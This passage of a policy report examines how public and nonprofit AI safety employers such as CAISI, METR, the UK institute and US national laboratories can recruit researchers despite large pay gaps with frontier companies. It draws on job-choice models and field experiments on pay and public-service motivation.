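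The survey is better evidence that trainees stayed in AI safety than that they accepted lower pay to do it. The 78% includes alignment staff at frontier companies as well as people at nonprofits, in government and at universities. A graduate who joined Anthropic's safety team would count the same as one who joined the UK institute, although the first gave up no pay. The answers also predate METR's latest pay rises, and a trainee finishing in 2026 faces a larger gap between a company offer and most others.

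As with the UK institute's recruits, the number who turned down a company offer would be far more informative.

### From nonprofit to company

People also move from nonprofits to the companies. Karnofsky went to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the safety field. There seems to be no public count of researchers who have made this move, so it is unclear whether the nonprofits gain or lose researchers overall. Fortune's general figures on hiring and departures favour the companies, with Anthropic hiring 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left.

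Sometimes a whole organisation stops being a nonprofit. Apollo Research, which had tested models as a nonprofit since 2023, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn profits for its owners but also has a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It said that demand for its research and testing was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It raised money from investors to build products, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents. Donors still pay for some of its research.

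To protect its mission, Apollo bought the old nonprofit's intellectual property at an independently assessed price. It also reserved one of its three board seats, and later two of six, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The other directors will outnumber them. Luthien, another safety group making the same change, has authorised a similar seat but set no date for filling it. Meanwhile, its founders hold shares with seven times the normal votes, so its mission depends mainly on them.

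Unlike a nonprofit, a company can give its staff shares, which could narrow the pay gap. However, Apollo said it became a company because of the scale of the work, not to help with recruitment. Apollo also loses some independence, since it hopes to sell safety tools to the kind of company whose models it tests. METR avoids most of that conflict by refusing company money.

OpenAI, the most famous example, began as a nonprofit and had finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation by November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025). The original nonprofit still oversees the business and was to receive a stake worth roughly $130 billion. A researcher who gives up shares to join a nonprofit thus risks having its leaders and investors change its purpose, as the government changed CAISI's in 2025. The risk is smaller than the one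 CAISI's staff took, and the change usually comes with more warning.

### Few donors and shared beliefs

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. It is also a major donor to the research group Epoch AI, which lists about $26 million in grants from Coefficient in 2026 (Epoch AI's *Funders*). Coefficient also supported Apollo under its old name. If it changed its priorities, several employers could have to cut jobs at once. METR has spread this risk across more donors. Resolution hopes to find other donors too, and expects new money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who profit from Anthropic's listing. In that case, much of the money for independent safety research would come from the success of the companies that research is meant to keep in check.

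The people also know each other. Irving hired Barnes at OpenAI years before either led a nonprofit. METR shares a building in Berkeley with other safety groups and some company staff, and it has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges praises METR for its candour but thinks these ties disqualify it as a check on Anthropic. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and METR might have to do so under the same rule.

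METR's social ties to AI company researchers are a serious objection to relying on it as an auditor, but METR also recruits through them. A company researcher who already knows METR's staff can find out what the work is like and whether the leaders are good, and will lose few friends by moving. A strict rule against social ties would exclude many of the experienced people METR most needs.

Shared beliefs matter at least as much as friendship. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he is less confident than many company researchers that a model trained to behave well on familiar tasks will still behave well once it is much more capable. He and Amodei were already disagreeing about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Irving suspects an "evaporative cooling" effect, in which doubters gradually leave the companies, so the remaining staff are more optimistic on average. If he is right, the nonprofits have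 been hiring the people who were easiest to persuade, and each further recruit will take more persuading.

An employer recruiting from outside this community cannot assume that candidates fear a catastrophe or have heard of its scientists. It may be able to offer them other purposes, such as national security or good public science, but METR and Resolution provide little evidence of how well those would work. Still, each outside recruit adds someone to the field, whereas Resolution's first hires only moved between safety employers.

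Such recruits may also cost more. METR's advertised pay range for a security engineer in August 2026 was about 15% higher at both ends than its range for a researcher in March. Some of the difference may reflect five months of rising pay. But almost any technology company can use a good security engineer, and someone who has never worked in AI safety has less reason to accept lower pay to work in it.

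## What studies of pay and motivation show

METR, Resolution and the government institutes differ from the companies in pay, mission and working conditions, so their hiring records cannot show which of these persuaded a particular researcher. Economists have separated the effects of these factors in other occupations, either by comparing several job offers that the same scientist received or by advertising one public job on different terms in different places. The most relevant experiments took place in Mexico, Zambia and Uganda. The sums were tiny compared with an AI company's offer, but the experiments are still useful because they test whether better pay drives away the people who care most about the work, a worry for any public employer thinking of raising salaries.

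### A model of job choice

Suppose a researcher has one offer from a public employer and one from a frontier company. Each job has a value made up of three amounts, all in dollars a year:

- Pay (W) includes equity, at whatever the researcher expects the shares to be worth.
- Mission value (M) is the most pay the researcher would give up for the good they expect to do in the job, including any satisfaction from doing it in person.
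- The value of working conditions (C) is the most they would give up for everything else about the job.

The researcher takes the public job if

W(public) + M(public) + C(public) > W(company) + M(company) + C(company).

Moving pay to one side gives

[M(public) − M(company)] + [C(public) − C(company)] > W(company) − W(public).

Only the difference between how much a researcher values the public job's mission and the company's mission counts towards closing the pay gap. Someone who values the public job's mission at $350,000 and the company's at nothing is therefore much easier to recruit to the public job than someone who values both at $500,000.

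The dollar value of a mission also depends on wealth, so willingness to accept a low salary is partly a sign of savings.

Suppose 100 researchers each face a pay gap of $300,000 a year, close to the gap for the new PhD in the earlier CAISI example. Suppose also that each values the company's better working conditions at $50,000 a year, and that they differ only in how much more they value the public mission than the company's.

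| Extra value of the public mission, a year | Researchers |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| $100,000 | 24 |
| $200,000 | 16 |
| $300,000 | 10 |
| $400,000 | 6 |
| $600,000 | 4 |

A researcher accepts only if the extra mission value is more than $350,000, the pay gap plus the company's advantage in conditions. Ten do.

| Change | Extra mission value needed | Number who accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | over $350,000 | 10 |
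| Public pay rises by $100,000 | over $250,000 | 20 |
| Public conditions improve by $100,000 for everyone | over $250,000 | 20 |
| Both of these | over $150,000 | 36 |
| Public conditions improve by $200,000 for half of each group only | over $150,000 or $350,000 | 23 |
| The company's mission gains $100,000 in everyone's eyes | over $450,000 | 4 |

A pay rise and an equally valuable improvement in conditions attract the same number of people, but they can cost very different amounts. The pay rise costs $2 million a year for 20 recruits, and half of that goes to the ten who would have come anyway, so each additional recruit costs $200,000 a year on top of the original salary. An agreement giving staff access to unreleased models might cost little more for 20 people than for ten, although computing power would be harder to share.

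If two job improvements have the same average value to researchers, one that half of them value highly attracts more people than one that everyone values moderately. A public employer might therefore do better to offer something unusual, such as classified work or years of uninterrupted theoretical work, than to make the job slightly more pleasant for everyone.

None of the 100 would accept the job if they faced the senior researcher's pay gap of $780,800. A raise of $100,000 would not change that, because a raise attracts only people who are already close to accepting. Attracting even the four most committed would take a raise of over $230,000, which would more than double the federal maximum.

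The example also shows the difference between dilution and deterrence, which discussions of public pay often confuse. The ten people who accept at the original salary value the public mission at an average of $480,000 more than the company's. After the $100,000 raise, 20 people accept and the average falls to $390,000. The raise dilutes commitment, but all of the original ten are still willing to come. Deterrence is more serious, because higher pay makes committed people think less of the job. If the raise made the public mission look $200,000 less valuable, only four people would accept the higher salary, compared with ten at the original one.

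### Why motivated staff still need competitive pay

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), the economists Besley and Ghatak worked out how an employer with a mission should pay people who share it. In their model, a worker's project succeeds with a probability equal to the worker's effort, *e*, which costs the worker *e*²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage *w*, plus a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. A motivated worker also gains satisfaction *θ* from success if they believe in the employer's mission.

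The worker's best choice is *e* = *b* + *θ*. Motivation and bonus are perfect substitutes, so an employer whose staff share its mission can get the same effort for less money. However, the worker will stay only if the job is at least as good as the outside option, *u*. At the chosen level of effort, the job is worth (*b* + *θ*)²/2 + *w*. When the outside option is good enough to matter, setting this equal to *u* gives

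*b* = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − *θ*.

With a fixed wage of zero and an outside option worth 0.32, someone indifferent to the mission needs a bonus of 0.8, while someone with a *θ* of 0.3 needs 0.5. If the outside option rises to 0.405, they need 0.9 and 0.6. The discount for motivation stays at 0.3, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as outside pay rises. The UK institute has held salaries flat at the top of its scale while company pay has risen. A public employer that does this can keep recruiting the same kind of person only if its mission or conditions become more attractive.

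Besley and Ghatak also show why a good match between employer and worker is easily lost in government. Voters can replace the politicians who set an agency's mission. If the mission changes, staff who joined for the old one lose motivation until people who prefer the new one replace them. CAISI's change of purpose in 2025 fits this description. An employer can reduce such losses by compromising on the mission. In the model, the best mission lies halfway between what the employer and the worker would each choose, because the compromise lowers the bonus needed and still produces more effort. Letting safety researchers choose some of their own projects would be a practical way to compromise.

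In Besley and Ghatak's theory, commercial firms can have missions, just as governments and charities can. Their example is The Body Shop, which opposed testing cosmetics on animals. Anthropic can also benefit from researchers' willingness to accept lower pay for a mission, and it can offer them shares as well. The part of the theory about bonuses is less relevant to government researchers, who earn mostly fixed salaries.

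### What scientists give up to publish

Economists have tried to measure what freedom to publish is worth to scientists. Comparing different people's salaries gives a misleading answer. Suppose a very good biologist is offered $120,000 with freedom to publish and $140,000 without it, while a weaker one is offered only $90,000 without it. The offers without that freedom average $115,000, so jobs that allow publishing appear to pay $5,000 more, even though the good biologist would have to give up $20,000 to publish.

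Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers and compared the offers each person received. The jobs with more scope for open science paid less, even when university offers were excluded, so low academic salaries do not explain the difference. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person, as one would expect if the best scientists receive offers that are better in every respect.

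*The Price of Silence* examines how much extra pay individual scientists would want before taking a job that barred them from publishing. Those who valued publishing mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less than those who valued it for advancing knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists wanted more. The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer more idealistically than they would behave.

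If AI safety researchers resemble Stern's biologists, CAISI's 2026 restrictions on publishing will have put off the strongest candidates most, and the federal pay ceiling left it little room to offset this with higher pay. The biologists are a closer comparison than the village health workers because they were highly trained people choosing between professional jobs. But they gave up pay for scientific freedom, which is a working condition, so their choices do not show how much pay anyone would give up for a public mission.

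### Whether higher pay deters public-spirited applicants

Frederico Finan, an economist who studied public recruitment in Mexico, explained the case for low pay in an interview with Government Executive (2013). An employer that offers a penny can be sure that anyone who accepts loves the job, he said, while one that offers $100,000 will get many more applicants, including some who came for the money.

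In 2011, Mexico's federal government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent municipalities, which let Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi test how pay affects who applies. As they report in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), the programme advertised 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 randomly selected localities and 3,750 pesos in another 41. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that tested their reasoning and personality. It also measured their public service motivation with a standard questionnaire on subjects such as civic duty, compassion and self-sacrifice.

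The higher salary attracted more able applicants. On average, they had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public service motivation. This difference is small, but if higher pay strongly deterred public-spirited people, their score would have been lower. Applicants may have exaggerated their public spirit, though those who applied at the lower salary had just as much reason to.

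Higher pay also made people more likely to accept a job offer. *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports that 42.9% accepted at the lower salary and that the rate was 15.1 percentage points higher at the higher salary. Each extra ten kilometres from home cut acceptance by 2.7 points at the lower salary but made almost no difference at the higher one. The number of applicants was 26% greater at the higher salary, though this difference could have been due to chance.

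An experiment in Uganda had the opposite result for motivation. BRAC, a large nongovernmental organisation, was recruiting women from its microfinance groups as part-time health promoters, who visit households, give health advice and sell products such as soap and pain relievers. Promoters' earnings varied widely, so BRAC could truthfully advertise different earnings for the same job. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, some leaflets gave earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), some up to 30,000, and others at least 7,000.

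Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, showed 6,845 women leaflets with different pay figures for a community health job and asked what they expected of it. About 40% of the comparison group thought the job was more about earning money than improving community health. The highest pay figure raised that share by 6.9 percentage points. In a separate recruitment drive among 4,863 women, the highest figure attracted more applicants but made women who had previously volunteered in health less likely to apply. Deserranno concludes that candidates treated high pay as evidence that the job did less for the community. This deterred some committed people from a job they would otherwise have wanted.

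The women who joined after seeing the highest figure also performed fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and after two years they were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those recruited with the lowest figure. That is a 72% higher dropout rate, which implies that roughly a third of them left, compared with a fifth of the lowest-figure group. Deserranno attributes this to the loss of socially motivated recruits. Another explanation is disappointment, because most of them will have earned much less than 200,000 shillings. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020), which reports a similar experiment in Zambia, describes the 14-point difference as the effect of an unwelcome surprise about earnings.

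Ashraf and colleagues varied the career prospects advertised for a job instead of its pay. In 2010 Zambia's government was creating a civil service post for rural health workers. Recruitment posters in 24 of 48 districts, selected at random, emphasised the chance to become a nurse or clinical officer, while those in the other 24 emphasised service to the community. Neither poster mentioned a salary. Once hired, all recruits received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied.

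The career posters attracted people with better exam results. Among the 1,585 applicants who came to interviews, average public spirit was lower in the career districts, though the difference could have been due to chance. Among applicants with the best exam results, public spirit did not differ between the districts. Hiring panels gave most weight to skill, so they mainly hired from this group. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings as recruits from the other districts. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

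Ashraf and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the job-choice model. Very able people usually have better alternatives, so those who apply for a modest public job must have an unusually strong wish to help, while less able applicants need no such motive. Better career prospects therefore attract some people of middling ability who care less about helping, but an employer can largely avoid them by picking the most able applicants.

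### Why the experiments disagree

The job in Deserranno's study was unfamiliar to candidates and combined voluntary work with selling, so the advertised earnings helped them guess which part mattered more. In Mexico, the higher salary was for a full-time government post with a clear public purpose, so it probably changed people's opinion of the job much less. BRAC responded to the Ugandan results by playing down money in its recruitment and emphasising that the role was voluntary. A government advertising a conventional salaried post would have less reason to do this.

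The employers also differed in how many candidates they had to choose from. BRAC had about two applicants per vacancy at the lowest advertised earnings and three at the highest. Zambia interviewed nearly five for each post, and Mexico had more than six. With so few candidates, BRAC could do little to screen out people who had come mainly for the money. The Zambian result is also less reassuring for a public AI employer, which may receive hundreds of applications for a junior post but have only one or two serious candidates to lead a research team.

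A further reason is that ability and public spirit may go together in some populations and not in others. Dal Bó and colleagues show that if the two are unrelated, higher pay lowers the average motivation of applicants, as in the example of 100 researchers. But if the most public-spirited people also tend to have much better-paid alternatives, a low salary excludes them and a higher one attracts them. This could be true of AI safety, where several of the researchers most worried about catastrophe have held senior company jobs, but nobody has measured it across the field.

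The studies also measured success differently. The Mexican study recorded motivation at the exam and did not follow recruits into their jobs, whereas the Ugandan and Zambian studies measured performance on the job. Those two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest, because average public spirit among applicants fell in Uganda and may have fallen in Zambia too.

Recruitment messages do not always have large effects. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, an undated set of slides on community health workers who watch for contagious diseases, reports that changes in recruitment made little difference, while financial incentives and community monitoring mattered. So an employer may gain more from improving the job than from rewriting the advertisement.

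### When the alternative pays several times as much

The Mexican results are the hardest to apply to senior researchers. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their previous jobs, and the two salaries offered fell on either side of that figure. Only 14% were employed when they applied. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that each 1% increase in pay brought in about 2% more recruits, but that estimate comes from a 33% raise that took the job from slightly worse than applicants' usual alternative to slightly better. The same raise at the top of the UK institute's scale would add about $65,000 and close only 8% of the senior researcher's pay gap.

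The estimate is more relevant to people whose other options pay close to the public salary, most clearly academics without a company offer and perhaps new PhDs who want to stay in Britain. An extra £15,000 could decide whether they take the public job, as the extra 1,250 pesos did for many people in Mexico.

Ashraf and colleagues' explanation should become stronger as the outside offer grows, because a person who turns down $780,800 a year must have a substantial reason. But that reason could be exhaustion, a family move, a quarrel with a manager or existing wealth rather than public spirit. The Zambian evidence cannot show which reason would be most common among AI researchers, since about 70% of the applicants were farmers and few had well-paid alternatives. Interviewers at a public employer would have to find out why each researcher applied.

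In their Zambian study, Ashraf and colleagues treat better career prospects as higher expected future pay. Such prospects can narrow the pay gap with industry without the employer raising salaries. Suppose that two years at CAISI would raise a new PhD's later pay at a company by $100,000 a year for five years. The extra $500,000 would nearly make up for the $540,000 forgone during those two years. The Zambian findings suggest that advertising this benefit need not attract a less public-spirited group of top candidates, though it would encourage them to leave for industry.

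Higher pay seems unlikely to deter applicants as it did in Uganda, at any salary a government could offer. Most AI safety researchers can ask someone who works at a public institute what it does, so they don't need to infer its purpose from its pay. They would also compare that pay with a company's, and a raise from $195,000 to $300,000 would hardly make a federal job look lucrative to someone with an offer of $976,000. The risk is greater for recruits from outside the field who know little about the employer, though even they could learn more from an interview than from the salary.

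A public employer therefore has little reason to keep pay low to protect its mission. The more important unknown is how many people would accept at each salary, and experiments on senior researchers are unlikely to settle this. To detect reliably whether a new offer raised the share willing to apply from 10% to 15%, an institute would need about 680 people in each of two groups. That is more than three times the number of safety staff Olson counted at the four companies. A trial among doctoral students would be much easier to run, and their answers would be more useful for a programme recruiting people early in their careers.

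## What a national laboratory could offer, and to which researchers

A national laboratory can hire people for government work without putting them on the federal pay scale, which is one of CAISI's main constraints. But the Energy Department still oversees the laboratories' pay, and the salaries they advertise for AI staff are only a little higher than CAISI's.

### How a contractor sets pay

The contractor that runs a laboratory draws up its pay ranges and its policy on raises, and the Energy Department approves them. Within those limits, the contractor decides what each person earns. Under the department's acquisition regulation, *Compensation for personal services*, officials normally don't need to review an individual's pay. However, if the government covers at least half of a person's pay, the contractor needs approval to raise that pay above a threshold set by the contracting officer,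 the official who manages the contract.

The Department of Energy's *Contractor Human Resource Management Programs* (2026), an order dated August 5, replaced rules from 2020. Contracting officers now approve the design of a pay programme at the start and check how it is working at least once during the contract. They also approve the pay of the laboratory's top official, and of any key personnel named in the contract, before the government reimburses it. The pay of the head of an AI safety programme would need this approval only if the contract named the post.

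Officials judge whether a laboratory's pay is reasonable by comparing it with the market. *Approval Procedures for Fiscal Year (FY) 2025* (Gonzalez, 2024) tells them to use employers of the same size, in the same industry and area, that do similar work outside government. A laboratory may aim to pay above the middle of the market for skills it classes as critical, and may offer recruitment and retention bonuses.

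This test works badly for AI. If most candidates refused a laboratory's offers, or half its AI team resigned, that would not count as evidence that higher pay was reasonable. Managers could cite the refusals to show that the work needed more money, but they would still need market data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California could point to METR, in nearby Berkeley, which pays researchers up to $503,116. But METR has 35 staff and Livermore has thousands, so an official could object that the two are not comparable. Frontier companies are also a difficult comparison, because Gonzalez wanted officials to compare base pay with base pay. That leaves out equity, which made up nearly half of the senior researcher's company package in the earlier example.

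The law also caps how much of one person's pay the government will reimburse. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) put the cap at $671,000 for 2025. Consultants Shire and Buchanan (2026) applied the same formula in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* and got an unofficial figure of $695,000 for 2026. The cap covers salary, bonuses and deferred pay. A contractor can pay more, but must cover the excess itself. Agency heads can make exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills the government needs, but no agency did so in fiscal 2014 or 2015, according to a law firm's note, *FAR Council Finalizes Rule Capping Allowable Compensation for All Employees*.

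The cap doesn't affect most AI staff, because their salaries are far below it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offers $138,480 in its *Machine Learning Postdoctoral Researcher* advertisement and at most $222,564 for a machine learning research engineer. More senior grades presumably pay more. The table repeats the earlier calculation of income forgone over two years for these salaries and for two higher ones that the cap would also allow.

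| Person and yearly pay | Two-year loss, without equity | Two-year loss, with equity |
|---|---|---|
| New PhD at CAISI, $120,579 | $330,000 | $540,000 |
| New PhD at Livermore, $138,480 | $294,000 | $504,000 |
| Senior researcher at CAISI, $195,200 | $616,000 | $1.56 million |
| Senior researcher at Livermore, $222,564 | $561,000 | $1.51 million |
| Senior researcher on METR's top research salary, $503,116 | none | $946,000 |
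| Senior researcher at the reimbursement cap, $695,000 | none | $562,000 |

At Livermore's advertised pay, the senior researcher would therefore be only about $55,000 better off over two years than on the civil service scale. If a laboratory matched METR's pay, the same person would gain more than ten times as much. The cap would not prevent this, but the market comparison, the budget and the laboratory's own pay ranges would be obstacles. A director who paid an AI researcher $500,000 would also have to explain it to experienced weapons physicists who earn much less.

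### What the laboratories do on AI safety now

Livermore and the Energy Department's cybersecurity office have built a testbed for the AI models that utilities and grid operators might use, FedScoop reported. Users upload a model and attack it. According to ExecutiveGov, the testbed then measures how likely the model is to behave unsafely, reveal sensitive data or perform worse when part of the system fails. This is safety testing, but its purpose is to protect the power grid, not to find out whether frontier models are dangerous.

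Other work is scattered. Livermore's postdoctoral advertisement lists AI safety and security among several possible projects. In its advertisement *Senior Artificial Intelligence Research Scientist (Scientist 4)*, Los Alamos National Laboratory seeks people to lead a new team on "trustworthy and reliable" AI for science and national security, inside a computational physics division. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration on a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The Institute for Law & AI counts the national laboratories among the government's few centres of AI expertise, but describes their teams as typically small and overextended.

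The big new programmes mostly fund the use of AI rather than checks on it. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on building AI models for science, according to CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*. The department's main AI initiative, the Genesis Mission, has 26 official challenges. One would have AI automate the safety paperwork of nuclear facilities, with software to test what the AI produces, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). An AI safety researcher could write those tests well. But neither programme, nor any 2026 law, appears to set aside money for studying the risks of frontier models.

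The government has given new testing work mainly to bodies other than the national laboratories. In August 2026 the Trump administration settled the details of voluntary tests of how well AI models can hack, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The National Security Agency decides which models are risky enough to be covered, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation wants FFRDCs to act as outside assessors, but the four it names all work mainly for the Defense Department. Even in chemistry, where the laboratories have long experience, a company, Scale AI, built the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

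*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a larger role for the laboratories, which would help NIST and other agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, much as the Energy Department already sorts nuclear facilities. The proposal is not law, and for now a researcher who joined a laboratory to work on frontier AI safety would be helping to start a programme, which suits some people much better than others.

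### The proposed National AI Laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists would rather start with a new institution. Its National AI Laboratory would be an FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department, not the Energy Department. It would measure what AI models can do, look for security risks and advise on standards and export controls. The Federation thinks the laboratory could recruit from the same pools as industry, partly because many senior company researchers feel held back by secrecy and by their employers' commercial priorities.

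The smaller of its two versions is a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff, costing a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which has roughly 700 staff and about $130 million a year in funding. In either version, researchers would experiment on existing models rather than train new ones of industrial size. These experiments would still require millions of dollars' worth of computing a year.

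That comparison works out at about $186,000 per employee, including computing, offices and everything else. The earlier estimate for a technical post at CAISI was higher, at $213,000 for salary and benefits alone. At the midpoint of METR's research range, with a third added for benefits, $130 million would pay for about 247 people and leave nothing for computing. Employing 700 people at that rate would take nearly three times the budget. The federation's cost figures therefore assume that most staff will accept ordinary public salaries.

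The federation wants the laboratory to open within two years. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months from the first announcement. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, and White House procurement officials would have to review the plan. The sponsor also needs enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The federation expected CAISI to provide it, which looks optimistic after a year in which CAISI lost directors and its hiring was frozen. An existing national laboratory could probably avoid most of this delay by starting a programme under its current contract.

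The weakest part of the proposal is the assumption that freedom to publish will make up for lower pay. Evidence on AI researchers in general suggests otherwise. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarises a study that followed 42,000 of them over two decades. Industry has attracted more and more of the younger and foreign-born researchers, and those who move there publish less and patent more. Many of them may well miss publishing, but they still took the better-paid jobs. The top 1% of company scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the difference in 2001.

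Safety researchers may care more about publishing than most, and the biologists in Stern's study did accept lower pay for open science, but nobody has shown that scientists will give up $750,000 a year for it. Company safety teams already publish a good deal of their work, so a laboratory could offer extra freedom only for the part that companies hold back. It would also have to classify some of its most interesting findings, such as a model's answers about nuclear weapons, which nobody should publish. Freedom to publish could attract people who are already leaning towards leaving, especially academics, but it looks far too weak to be the basis of a whole recruitment plan.

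### Measured against the UK institute

The UK institute's success rested on several working conditions besides its mission, and a national laboratory could reproduce only some of them.

Political attention would be the hardest thing for a national laboratory to offer. The UK institute can write to the prime minister and see him use its measurements in public a day later. A laboratory's findings would pass through the contractor and the Energy Department before they reached the White House, which has been gathering its own AI testing officials. One benefit of this distance is that a new administration cannot dismiss a contractor's staff as directly as it can federal employees on probation.

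A laboratory could not yet promise access to unreleased models either. Under the June 2026 executive order, participating companies give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the first outside partners get it, but that access goes to agencies. OpenAI has an agreement with the Energy Department on scientific discovery. Its models already run on laboratory supercomputers and are used in tests involving bioscience, according to *OpenAI and U.S. Department of Energy Formalize AI Collaboration*. Running a model on the laboratory's own machines might permit deeper tests than the chat interface the UK institute started with. A programme director should try to secure such access in a written agreement before recruiting anyone, because without it the best candidates would be giving up both pay and access to models.

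A laboratory needs no exception from civil service competition, whereas the UK institute had to negotiate one. Security clearance still slows a laboratory's hiring. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Research Scientist* (2026) and *Machine Learning Software Developer* (2026), both advertisements for machine learning posts, list a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret, as the anticipated level. Both posts require US citizenship and a drug test that includes marijuana. The UK institute takes people of almost any nationality, which is a large advantage because a growing share of industry's AI researchers were born abroad.

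A recruit to the UK institute also gains colleagues, joining more than 100 technical staff who work on AI risk. A national laboratory has weapons designers, chemists and biologists whom neither the institute nor most companies could match, but it has few people to discuss alignment with, which the first several hires would notice most.

The laboratories match or beat other employers on computing power. They run some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but other scientists need them too, so a recruit would care more about a guaranteed share of computing time than about the size of the machine.

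Classified knowledge is a laboratory's strongest offer. To tell whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are correct, and much of that information is secret. A company cannot study the question properly on its own, however much it pays. The UK institute also works with national security officials, but the United States has far more weapons scientists. A researcher who worries mainly about terrorists or hostile states could therefore do more useful work at a laboratory than at a frontier company. Access to classified knowledge would be of little use to someone who worries mainly about AI systems escaping human control.

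Livermore offers permanent posts, unlike the UK institute's specialist exceptions, but permanent staff are still exposed to budget cuts. WTTW News' *Staff Shakeup at Fermilab and Argonne as Buyouts Follow Budgeted Funding Drop* reported that two laboratories near Chicago offered staff money to leave after a proposed 2026 budget cut of about 14% to the Energy Department's science office. That office oversees many of the laboratories, but not the three that design nuclear weapons (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia).

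### The weapons connection

Some AI researchers would refuse to work for a nuclear weapons laboratory on any project. Surveys suggest that they are a minority, and that other researchers' willingness depends heavily on what the work is for.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They had little trust in national militaries and overwhelmingly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected much less to other military uses, such as logistics. In 2020, Aiken, Kagan and Page asked AI professionals at American companies about projects funded by the Defense Department. Most were positive or neutral about such projects, and they were more willing to work on them when the purpose was humanitarian.

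Both surveys are several years old and predate the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which may have hardened opinions. Neither covered nuclear laboratories or AI safety researchers specifically. Still, the surveys are mildly encouraging, because testing whether a model helps people build weapons resembles the humanitarian projects much more than it resembles work on autonomous weapons.

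A programme of 30 people can do without most of the researchers who object to weapons work, and national security will attract others. Losing the objectors would be a serious problem only if they included the senior scientist everyone else wanted to work with. A programme could reduce that risk by placing its unclassified research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does no classified work, and keeping only the classified tests at Livermore, which is within commuting distance.

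### People early in their careers

New PhDs are the best prospects. They would lose about $504,000 over two years at Livermore, but that is a third of the senior researcher's loss, and they hold no unvested shares. They would come for a good supervisor, plenty of computing power and a problem that their classmates at companies cannot work on. A laboratory can probably supply the computing power and the problem but not the supervisor, and without experienced safety researchers to mentor recruits it would struggle to compete with the UK institute.

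Citizenship requirements would exclude many others, since a large share of AI doctoral students at American universities come from abroad. A laboratory could hire some of them for unclassified projects.

New PhDs might stay for three to six years. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024) quoted Sandia's director as saying in February 2024 that people were "disproportionately leaving between three and seven years". This worried Sandia and Los Alamos because new staff need time to become proficient. But for a new AI safety programme, keeping a good researcher for five years would be a success. The evidence on new PhDs, mainly the UK institute's hiring record and the MATS survey, is indirect but better than the evidence on any other group.

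For early-career engineers, the alternative is often an ordinary technology firm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can't Attract & Keep It* describes a hypothetical graduate who is offered $145,000 by such a firm and $55,000 by the Pentagon. She applies to the Pentagon anyway, hears nothing for more than five weeks and takes the firm's offer. Livermore, by contrast, pays a machine learning postdoc within $7,000 of the firm's salary, and an engineer with more experience can earn over $200,000. If the laboratory answered applicants quickly and let new engineers start on unclassified work, its mission would only have to outweigh a modest amount of equity and a signing bonus.

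This argument works for general machine learning engineers but not for security engineers, whom METR pays at least $328,000. Because it uses a hypothetical graduate, it shows that a laboratory could compete on pay, but not how many engineers would want the job. Engineers who joined for the experience might reasonably leave after two to four years, because by then it would be worth more elsewhere.

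### Company staff and research leaders

Mid-career staff at frontier companies have the most reasons to stay, such as unvested shares and unfinished projects. According to the Federation of American Scientists, staff interviewed at seven national laboratories named industry salaries, expensive housing and remote locations as obstacles to recruitment. A researcher in San Francisco could work at Livermore without moving, but would have to move to the mountains of New Mexico to work at Los Alamos.

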